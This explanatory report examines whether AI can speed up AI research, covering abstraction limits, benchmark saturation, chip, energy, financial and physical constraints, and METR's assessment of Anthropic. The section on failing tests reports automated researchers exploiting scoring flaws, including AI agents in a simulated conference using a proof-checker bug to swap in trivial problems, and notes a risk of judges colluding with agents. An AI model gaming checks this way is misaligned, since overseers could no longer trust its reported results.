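Even with endless practice, AI might be limited to ideas that people have already had. Genewein and colleagues call this hypothesis, proposed by their colleague Alexander Lerchner, the abstraction barrier. Current models learned concepts such as force and causality from the writing of people, who had worked them out by observing the world. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that a model trained on as much text as today's models, but only on text reflecting science before Newton, could work out general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation.

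If the barrier is real, AI would have to form new concepts from raw observations and test them against the physical world. Intelligence could then grow only as fast as experimental science, no matter how much computing power was available.

The thought experiment is less decisive than it looks, because people who started with the same books took more than two centuries after Newton to discover general relativity, and they needed new instruments and thousands of scientists to do it. A fair test would let the model make observations and build on its own results. AlphaZero did something like this when it learned chess and Go from its own games. Genewein and colleagues add that large groups of AI systems might go far beyond human level even if no single system did.

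The barrier also might not stop the loop early, because automated researchers could make many improvements to AI by combining known ideas and testing the results. A shortage of new concepts would matter more once those improvements ran out.

### When the tests stop working

Each generation needs a way to tell whether the next is better, and tests become less useful as models approach a perfect score. Suppose a model answers 990 of 1,000 questions correctly. A successor that makes half as many mistakes would on average get only five more right, and chance alone can easily produce a difference of that size. Developers need harder questions, but Genewein and colleagues report that models are mastering new benchmarks faster and faster. Once models are better than every expert, people may be unable to write the questions or judge the answers.

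A flawed test can be worse than one that is too easy. Automated researchers try a great many changes and keep those that score well, so they are likely to exploit any mistake in the scoring. The loop could then keep raising scores without improving the AI.

Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference in which AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly to other agents. Several agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually started a boycott, but they could not punish the cheats or stop the experiment.

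AI can help with the problem by writing new tests, looking for suspicious results and competing against other systems, since a contest between two models never becomes too easy. Developers could also judge a system by its contributions to science, but important discoveries are rare, so this would give them little information about any single change. No one has yet found a practical way to measure general intelligence far above the human level. The conference organizers think the objectors could have contained the cheating if they had been able to impose penalties or call in the experimenters. Objectors with these powers would also have to resist persuasion by the agents they judged and any temptation to collude with them.

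## What limits do chips, energy, money and physics set?

Over the next few years, the supply of chips, electricity and money will limit how many AI systems can run and how large a model anyone can train. The laws of physics also limit computing, but today's computers are far from those limits. Shortages could delay the arrival of machines that far surpass people, but only physical limits could prevent it permanently.

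### Packaging, memory and logic

The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter now grows about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and the apparent slowdown may reflect a lull before Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, began selling its next generation.

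In an AI chip, logic dies do the calculations, stacks of high-bandwidth memory supply them with data, and advanced packaging connects the two closely enough for the data to move quickly. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 percent of the world's supply of this packaging and memory, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic dies. Most of the other advanced logic dies went into phones, personal computers and networking equipment.

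The worst shortage has moved from packaging to memory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) dates the packaging shortage to late 2024 and early 2025. Memory then became scarcer, partly because each new chip uses more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the earlier H200. By the end of 2025, memory made up about two thirds of what the four designers spent on components, and some customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, a South Korean memory maker.

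SK Hynix expects the memory shortage to last until 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). The company has an interest in making memory sound scarce, but its customers seem to agree, since they have already reserved more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. It plans to spend about a third more on new capacity this year than last, a small increase compared with the growth in demand for AI chips.

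Packaging is also still scarce. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes and packages most of the leading AI chips, has been adding capacity, but its chief executive still called packaging "extremely tight" in July 2026, according to *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026). *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC's most advanced logic chips were also in short supply by September.

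AI companies can get more logic dies for a while by outbidding phone and computer makers. Going from 12 percent of the supply to all of it would give them 8.3 times as many dies but leave none for new phones. If their demand for computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, this would be enough for about two years and four months, or just over four years if each die also became 1.5 times as powerful every year. Any further growth would have to come from new factories or better chips.

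Chip makers have good reason to be cautious about building those factories. If demand keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, a factory that takes three years to build will open to a market 16 times as large, but if the boom ends first, it will open to a glut. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) raises this risk for memory chips, an industry that has been through many booms and busts.

### Electricity and building time

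Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, a little under 2 percent of the world's total. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that they would use about 1,000 by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase. The agency said that slow grid connections and a shortage of power equipment were holding back growth, along with the shortages of memory and packaging. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the grids there can now support.

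The projection is hard to reconcile with the current growth in chips. If the world's AI computing power grew 2.5-fold a year for five years, it would become about 98 times as large. If chips also became 1.5 times as energy-efficient each year, or 7.6 times over the five years, AI would need about 13 times as much electricity. If it used 100 of the 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, it would need about 1,300 in 2030, more than the agency expects for all data centres together. So either the projection is too low, or chips' energy efficiency will improve much faster, or growth in computing power will slow before 2030.

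The largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI also found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The power plants and chip factories that supply data centres take longer to build. The times in the table are rough and leave out much of the planning.

| What companies have to build | Time to build it |
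|---|---|
| Large AI data centre | Under 2 years |
| Gas power plant | 2 to 3 years, plus any wait for turbines |
| Chip factory | 3 to 4 years |
| Major power line | 5 to 10 years or more |
| Nuclear power station | About 10 years for the latest American reactors |

TSMC started building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production there at the end of 2024. Some AI companies avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own power, as xAI did with gas turbines at its data centre in Memphis.

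Local opposition can stop data centre projects. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that it led developers to cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026, and projects worth $85 billion over three years. The loss is small because the industry now spends several times that amount every year, but opposition could grow as data centres take up more land and power.

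### Can the economy pay for it?

Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. The historical trend of 2.5-fold growth a year can't continue for long. At that rate, spending would reach $39 trillion after four years, which is more than the world now invests in everything, and $98 trillion after five, compared with a world economy that produces about $120 trillion a year. Cunningham and colleagues count this limit among the best arguments against acceleration. They write that we "run out of GDP" unless productivity grows fast enough to pay for the investment.

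Investment in data centres, hardware and networking rose from 0.7 to 1.4 percent of American GDP by the first quarter of 2026. At 2.5-fold growth a year, it would pass 20 percent within three years.

Sources disagree about whether money is already the main constraint. The Information, a technology news outlet, describes capital as the primary bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, and a projection by the consultancy McKinsey that demand could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030. The total investment could approach $7 trillion. Big technology companies can no longer pay for this from their current income alone. In June 2026, Epoch AI estimated that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter.

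Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that they and the AI companies can borrow what they need, at least for now. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and lenders have since committed nearly $50 billion to its chips and data centres. Google and the chip company Broadcom, which both profit from the deal, agreed to cover some of the losses if the payments stopped. But investors also lent $4.5 billion without such a guarantee, at a higher interest rate.

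By Huang's figure, one gigawatt costs about $50 billion. The Anthropic deal is good evidence that a fast-growing company can borrow for one very large project, but weak evidence that investors would fund 150 more by 2030. They would be lending against revenue that does not exist yet. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI companies' revenue is growing around threefold a year, while Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that spending on compute is growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Ganglani reports that SK Hynix's shares lost about half their value between mid-2026 and late October because investors feared that AI spending would slow down.

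### What if spending stopped rising?

Even if AI companies spent the same amount on chips every year, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year at Genewein and colleagues' rates of improvement for chips and algorithms. The table shows how long effective compute would take to grow a thousandfold under different assumptions.

| What keeps improving | Growth per year | Time to grow a thousandfold |
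|---|---|---|
| Spending, chips and algorithms | 11.25-fold | 2 years 10 months |
| Chips and algorithms | 4.5-fold | 4 years 7 months |
| Algorithms only | 3-fold | 6 years 3 months |
| Chips, and algorithms at half the usual factor (1.5-fold) | 2.25-fold | 8 years 6 months |

The last row uses Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of progress in small training runs. It may be the most realistic of the three rows that assume budgets stop growing, because some of the improvement in algorithms came from using them in ever larger runs. Even so, a thousandfold gain would take less than a decade. Without growing budgets, the same gain would take 1.6 to 3 times as long as with them, which might give people extra years to adapt, but the machines would keep improving.

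Compute per dollar might even improve faster for a while. SK Hynix's operating profit was about 80 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so its memory sells for about five times what it costs to make and sell. If demand stopped growing and the shortage ended, prices could fall a lot.

### How AI could loosen these limits

AI could help produce the things it is short of by designing more efficient chips and controlling robots that build factories and power plants. Better AI also brings companies more revenue, which they can spend on more chips.

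Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine these loops in a single economic model. In the technological loop, progress and automation in one research sector make research in other sectors more productive. For instance, better chips let software researchers run more experiments, and better software helps engineers design chips. In the economic loop, better technology raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if neither could do so alone.

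To test this condition, economists can write the network as a matrix. It has a row and a column for each quantity that builds up over time, such as algorithmic efficiency, training compute or data. Each entry is the percentage by which additions to one quantity rise when the stock of another rises by 1 percent. Growth accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the loops, is above 1.

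Cunningham and colleagues apply this result to AI and get a condition that one can write as:

*r* + *yt* + *yx* > 1

The first term, *r*, is the strength of the software loop, as in the growth model. The other two terms describe economic loops, and both depend on *y*, the percentage by which output rises when AI capability rises by 1 percent. In the second term, extra output pays for more training compute and data, and *t* measures how much these raise capability. In the third, extra output pays for more experiments and automated researchers, and *x* measures how much these raise capability through better algorithms. The condition assumes that investment grows in proportion to output.

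Suppose *r* is 0.8, so that software progress would fade if the supply of chips stayed fixed. If *y* is 0.2, *t* is 1 and *x* is 0.4, the sum is 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.08 = 1.08, and progress accelerates. If *y* is 0.1 instead, the sum is 0.94 and progress still fades. Whether progress accelerates in this example depends on how much money better AI brings in.

Nobody has a good estimate of *y*. It is clearly above zero for a single AI company, since better models have brought in revenue that pays for more chips, but it may be much smaller for the world economy. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI's measured contribution to GDP is still small compared with its abilities. A company can outgrow the economy only while it can take money and chips from other uses.

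Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. When AI did all software research and just 5 percent of the work in other sectors, growth reached a singularity within six years. Because that 5 percent is so small, an explosion might not have to wait for robots to run whole factories. Bottlenecks did not change the result if the automation of tasks advanced fast enough, but it remains uncertain whether it would.

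The singularity in the simulation is best read as a sign that growth could rise far above its historical trend within a few years of full automation. Construction could slow this rise, because revenue from a new model adds computing power only after it has paid for a factory or data centre, which takes years to build. Cunningham and colleagues likewise expect the economic loops to be slower than the software loop.

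The slowest loops may nevertheless be the most likely to sustain themselves. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimated the probability that each loop alone would be enough to keep progress accelerating. It gave about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. These estimates are judgements, and they don't cover how soon the acceleration would happen.

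The production loop relies less on new ideas, which is one reason for optimism about it. Today, doubling the number of machines without adding workers less than doubles the output of goods. If machines did all the work, twice as many of them could make twice as many new machines, given enough raw materials and energy. Trammell and Korinek conclude from a review of economic models that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even if people still did all the research. Automating research without automating production might not have that effect.

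If a group of factories and robots could build a complete copy of itself every two years, and each copy could do the same, there would be 32 times as many after ten years, even with no improvement in technology. This growth would be exponential, but its rate would rise only if better designs shortened the two years. No industry comes close to this today. People still do most construction work, and a chip factory depends on machines and materials from hundreds of suppliers.

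### Landauer's limit and the brain

Self-replicating factories would still have to obey the laws of physics, which set a minimum energy for some computations. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much heat:

*E* = *kT* ln 2

Here *T* is the absolute temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. A bit can be 0 or 1 before a computer erases it, but has only one possible value afterwards. The laws of thermodynamics require the lost uncertainty to reappear as disorder in the surroundings, in the form of heat. At room temperature the limit is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased.

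Nvidia's B200, a widely used AI chip, does about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and draws about 1,000 watts. Each operation therefore takes:

1,000 ÷ (2.25 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules

This is 150 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. An operation on 16-bit numbers usually erases many more bits, and the number depends on the circuit. If it erases 16, the chip uses about 10 million times the minimum energy. If it erases 1,000, the chip uses about 150,000 times the minimum, so the energy per operation could still halve 17 times.

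Today's kind of transistor will probably stop improving long before then. Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that chips made with it could become only about 200 times more efficient than they were then. Going much further would require a different technology. Even Landauer's limit applies only to computers that erase information. A reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run each step backwards, could in principle use less energy, though it would have to run slowly.

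The human brain runs on about 20 watts. Whether this makes it more efficient than a chip depends on how many operations a second a computer needs to match it, which nobody knows. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith discussed estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ in a 2020 report. The table shows the power that B200 chips would need to reach each level, excluding cooling and other equipment.

| Operations a second needed to match a brain | Power needed | Compared with the brain's 20 watts |
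|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 4.4 watts | about a fifth |
| 10¹⁵ | 440 watts | 22 times |
| 10¹⁷ | 44,000 watts | 2,200 times |

The brain shows that human-level intelligence is possible on 20 watts. If engineers could match its efficiency, a one-gigawatt data centre could run the equivalent of 50 million brains. At Landauer's limit, a machine with the brain's power supply could erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If each operation erased 1,000 bits, it could do 7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, which is 7,000 times the middle estimate for a brain. Energy would not prevent such a machine from surpassing people, though it would not necessarily be 7,000 times as intelligent.

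### The speed of light and Bremermann's limit

The speed of light limits how large a fast mind can be, because no signal can travel faster. The fastest nerve signals travel at around 100 metres a second, so they take about 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres wide. Light travels 450 kilometres in that time. A computer the size of a small country could therefore send signals from one side to the other as quickly as a brain does.

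A mind that ran a million times faster than a brain could be only about 45 centimetres wide if its signals had to cross it in a millionth of the time they take to cross a brain. A larger machine would have to think more slowly or divide its work among parts that communicate less often. This would not stop AI from surpassing people, whose organisations already divide work this way and take minutes or days to pass on a message.

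In 1962, the biophysicist Hans Bremermann published a limit on how fast any matter can process information. Einstein's equation *E* = *mc*² gives the energy in a given mass, and quantum mechanics limits how fast a system with that energy can change from one distinguishable state to another. Dividing *c*² by Planck's constant *h* gives about 1.36 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram. No practical computer could come near this rate, because it would have to turn its entire mass into energy and use all that energy for calculation.

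Bremermann's limit still means that growth in computing power must end. A computer with the mass of the Earth could process at most about 8 × 10⁷⁴ bits a second. AI chips now draw tens of gigawatts, enough for very roughly 5 × 10²² operations a second. If that rate grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach that limit in about 130 years, even if each operation processed only one bit.

Energy would run short sooner if AI stayed on Earth and chips stopped becoming more efficient. If data centres kept doubling their electricity use about every five years, as the International Energy Agency projects until 2030, then in roughly a century they would need as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If their use grew 2.5-fold a year, they would reach that level in about 16 years.

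## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI companies have used AI heavily in their own research for long enough to measure some of the effects. The evidence ranges from simple counts of code to an eleven-week outside investigation of Anthropic. AI has probably made research at Anthropic much faster, but it is less clear whether the acceleration could continue without more people and chips.

### Counting AI's share of the work

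AI wrote a few percent of the code that Anthropic approved in January 2025 and over 80 percent in May 2026, according to company figures that Chan and colleagues cite. These figures are weak evidence of how much research has sped up, because writing code is only part of a researcher's job. If coding used to take 30 percent of the working day and AI now does 80 percent of that coding instantly, the researcher saves 24 percent of the day and works about 1.3 times as fast. Checking the AI's code would use up some of the time saved.

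Another Anthropic figure comes closer to measuring automation. The share of research and development work that AI completed on its own, with people supervising only at a high level, rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Even if that work no longer took any human time, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up from it to about 1.35 times (1/0.74). The total effect could be larger, because AI also helps people with the other 74 percent. It could also be smaller, because some of the automated work may be tasks that nobody would have done by hand. Anthropic defines "high-level supervision" and collects the data itself.

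OpenAI reports that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally rose a hundredfold in six months. This figure measures spending, and OpenAI probably wouldn't spend so much on AI labour if its researchers found it useless. But the share must have started at 1 percent or less to grow that much, so most of the growth may reflect how little OpenAI used such models before.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a roughly eightfold rise in the lines of code that each Anthropic engineer added per day between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has used this rise to estimate how much AI speeds up researchers. He points out that if other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise the output of code only so far. For example, if engineers spent half their time coding and every line still needed as much planning and checking as before,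 instant coding would only double their output. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that AI has made planning and checking faster too, or that engineers now produce a lot of code that gets little of either. They might be testing many more ideas without finding good ones more often. Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree about the modelling assumptions and the conclusion.

### Why people overestimate their gains

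Surveys ask researchers how much AI helps them. Cunningham and colleagues report that technical workers in a METR survey put their gains at 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic's staff reported roughly fourfold gains with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that by November, informal reports from Anthropic's staff had reached about twelvefold with internal models.

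One problem with such answers is that "faster" can mean several things. In its May survey, METR (2026) distinguished gains in speed from gains in value. An engineer who uses AI to make a chart in one hour instead of ten can truthfully report a tenfold gain in speed. But if the chart was worth only two hours of work, nobody would have made it without AI, and the gain in value is only twofold. People do more of the tasks that AI speeds up, so averaging the speed-up over everything they now do exaggerates the benefit. Speed can also understate the benefit when AI lets someone do valuable work that they could not otherwise have done.

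METR (2026) thought that an earlier survey, which Anthropic had used in its February risk report, provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's own research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

METR (2025) ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, randomly deciding for each of their tasks whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, although the developers thought, on average, that it had cut their working time by 20 percent.

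METR also had an AI agent attempt a small set of the same tasks on its own. Its code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a manual review, so the tests alone would have greatly overstated the agent's usefulness.

### Better experiments

The trial used tools from early 2025, and its result is now out of date. In February, METR (2026) reported that a follow-up suggested newer models do speed developers up, but by then the study design had become unreliable. Some developers expected so much from AI that they no longer wanted to work without it, so the most enthusiastic users tended to stay out of the study. Those who took part held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. Lowering pay from $150 an hour to $50 may have made this worse. METR (2026) concluded that its new estimate was probably a lower bound on the true gain.

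METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids both problems. Every participant worked on the same task with AI, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of their own active time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

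This is probably the cleanest evidence that a better model makes people faster at AI research. But it was a pilot with a single task, and AI is especially good at optimising a script when every change can be timed. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI's contributions to this kind of work may soon bring diminishing returns, since it makes the easy improvements first. The pilot also compared people using two different models, so it cannot show how much faster either group was than people without AI.

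### Are the models improving faster?

If AI is speeding up research, the best models should be improving faster than before. The Epoch Capabilities Index is useful for checking this because it includes newer, harder benchmarks, so it can keep rising after models master the older ones. The best score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which was five points above the previous record and above the earlier trend.

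METR's time horizons have also grown quickly. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that they double about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The growth rate is rising only if the doubling time is getting shorter. It does seem to have shortened slightly from the 131 days that Tadepalli used, but METR has also changed its tasks.

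Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of AI progress since 2023 and found strong evidence of it in three, including its own index and METR's time horizons. The data fitted best with separate trend lines for ordinary models and "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump, followed by a trend two to three times as steep. Several other curves fitted almost as well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain.

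OpenAI released the first widely used reasoning model in 2024, when AI still did little AI research. Progress accelerated because people had found a better way to train models. So faster progress doesn't by itself show that AI is improving AI. Finding the cause requires evidence from inside an AI company.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR investigated this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks there. They interviewed around fifteen employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

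The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, AECI, which includes the company's unreleased models. METR compared the growth in scores since October 2025 with growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis for the estimate | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
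| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

Anthropic progressed 1.9 times as fast as before, so one year brought progress that would previously have taken nearly two. According to METR, the figure for all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

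METR guessed that AI causes about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old level. METR thought other factors had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025, but was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. Tadepalli objects that growth in compute for experiments brings AI's share below half. METR's claim about training compute doesn't rule this out, because Anthropic could have kept its training runs on trend while greatly expanding its experiments.

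METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life". Chan and colleagues report that at OpenAI, GPT-6 failed some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other companies move faster. It includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

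METR also depends on companies' goodwill for future access, and acknowledges that criticising redactions could put that access at risk. One team member received and turned down a job offer from Anthropic during this period, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. These limits make the assessment weaker than a study that others could repeat, but it is still much stronger than a company's survey of its own staff.

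### A threshold of two

Whether the speed-up is slightly below or above twofold matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company reaches this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause.

Anthropic's public risk report of August described a large but less than twofold speed-up from AI. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a confidential version was less definite, giving a central estimate just below two and calling a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. None of these methods is nearly precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so "about two" would have been a fairer description.

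METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

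### How much faster must the researchers be?

Doubling the pace of progress requires much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in three steps.

First, researchers improve algorithms, which are only one source of progress. If half of normal progress comes from larger training runs and these keep growing as before, algorithmic progress must become three times as fast to double the total (½ + 3 × ½ = 2). Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

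Second, research takes compute for experiments as well as researchers' time. If labour and compute matter equally, and the growth of compute doesn't change, research output rises only with the square root of labour. For algorithms to improve three times as fast, labour must then become nine times as productive. The full range for the required increase in productivity is four to nine times.

Third, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI must help more and more to keep progress at its new pace. Cotra estimates that this required about a tenfold gain in labour by late 2026.

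This is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff report, but the agreement is weaker support than it looks, because staff have overestimated such gains before and the calculation depends heavily on its assumptions. If experimental compute also reached three times the level expected from its usual growth, labour would need to become only three times as productive in the second step, since √(3 × 3) = 3. Tadepalli's argument about chips therefore reduces both the implied speed-up of researchers and AI's share of the credit.

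### "Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?"

The writer and technologist Ramez Naam put the sceptics' question in the title of a September 2026 essay. Sceptics point to the models that the public could test, which seemed to improve at much the same pace as before, apart from one large jump with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the trend line for its earlier models. That line rose 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of schedule. But Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only about one point above the line.

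Training a larger model can produce a one-time jump like this. If research had become twice as fast, later models should have stayed well above the old trend. Anthropic's index might also overrate Anthropic's own models, which would help explain why METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included other developers.

Sceptics can also point to how little has changed outside the AI companies, but this is weak evidence about AI research, because AI can speed up work that is easy to check long before it changes most businesses. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

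Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the public models alone could support the sceptical reading. But he argues that the single jump no longer fits once Anthropic's internal models are included. Adding the latest of these raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. METR is also confident that training compute had not grown unusually fast, which counts against the explanation that Anthropic simply built a bigger model.

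Both replies rely on data that Anthropic controls. The release of Fable 5.2 in November provided a partial check, because the model also scored above the earlier trend on Epoch AI's independent index. One more model above the trend does not establish a lasting change of pace, and the sceptical reading will be easier to test when more of the internal models become public.

Even many people who expected AI to speed up research did not expect this much so soon. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

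### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation of whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in outside inputs. They multiplied three numbers:

returns to research effort × gain in research effort per index point × index points per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

They set the first number at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both grown about threefold a year. The third is about 6.5, so the Epoch index rises about 6.5 points whenever effective compute grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.72), and about 15 points when it grows tenfold. This agrees well with past growth, since effective compute has grown roughly tenfold a year and the index has risen about 14 points a year.

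Each extra index point must therefore raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI for engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. They combined this with the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in April 2026:

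4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

Each point therefore added about 9 percent, well short of 15. The true figure was probably lower, because the staff very likely overestimated their gain and because labour is only part of research effort. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, a fourfold gain in labour only doubles research effort, or adds about 4 percent per point.

### A real speed-up from a weak loop

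Anthropic's progress could double in pace even if the loop is below the threshold. With a gain of 9 percent per point, the product of the three numbers is about 0.6 (1 × 0.09 × 6.5). Call the pace of progress that comes from hiring people and buying chips 1. The loop adds 0.6 times whatever the current pace is, so the pace *p* eventually settles where:

*p* = 1 + 0.6*p*

The solution is 2.5, so progress becomes two and a half times as fast as without the loop and then stops accelerating. If the company stopped adding people and chips, the 1 in the equation would become 0, and progress would gradually fade. A loop strength of 0.3 would make progress 1.4 times as fast, and a strength of 0.9 would make it 10 times as fast. The loop would stop needing growing support from outside only if its strength were 1 or more.

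The doubling that METR found is therefore about what we would expect from a feedback loop that is strong but cannot sustain itself. It is also compatible with a loop that only recently became self-sustaining and has not had time to accelerate much.

### What newer data do to the estimate

The 15 percent threshold depends on how fast algorithms improve for a given growth in research effort. The threefold figure for algorithms covers only the main training run. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of 3.5-fold to tenfold a year for all stages of development. Research effort may also have been growing faster, given the rise in OpenAI's use of AI researchers. The table shows the threshold for several combinations of the two growth rates. The ninefold growth in research effort is only an illustration.

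| Algorithms improve each year | Research effort grows each year | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 3-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 7% |
| 10-fold | 9-fold | 15% |
| 3-fold | 9-fold | 31% |

In the third row, a gain of 9 percent per point would already be enough. So the conclusion that the loop is too weak depends on growth rates that only the companies can measure accurately, and the public version of METR's assessment omits the estimates of algorithmic progress.

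The productivity gain per index point is also changing. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to rise, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The productivity gain that Anthropic staff reported tripled in seven months, from fourfold in April to twelvefold in November. If the models gained 8 index points in that time, as they would at the long-run rate, each point added about 15 percent, almost exactly the threshold. If they gained 16 points because progress had doubled in speed, each point added only about 7 percent.

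METR's experiment with Fable 5 found a speed-up of 1.8 times without relying on self-reports. This amounts to 15 percent per point only if the two models are about four points apart. If they are further apart, the gain per point is smaller, at least on this task. Repeating the experiment on many tasks with each new model would show whether the gain per point is rising, which a single estimate of AI's total benefit cannot show.

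Tom Davidson had earlier argued that the returns to research might be high enough for an explosion. After METR published its assessment, he reconsidered each stage of the loop in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026). His largest update is that a better model seems to add much more to research labour than he had thought. Extra labour also seems to raise total research effort somewhat more than he had thought, because progress accelerated even though training compute did not grow faster. This counts against the view that a shortage of compute would cancel out almost any gain in labour, but the shortage could still become severe later, when AI has made labour far more plentiful.

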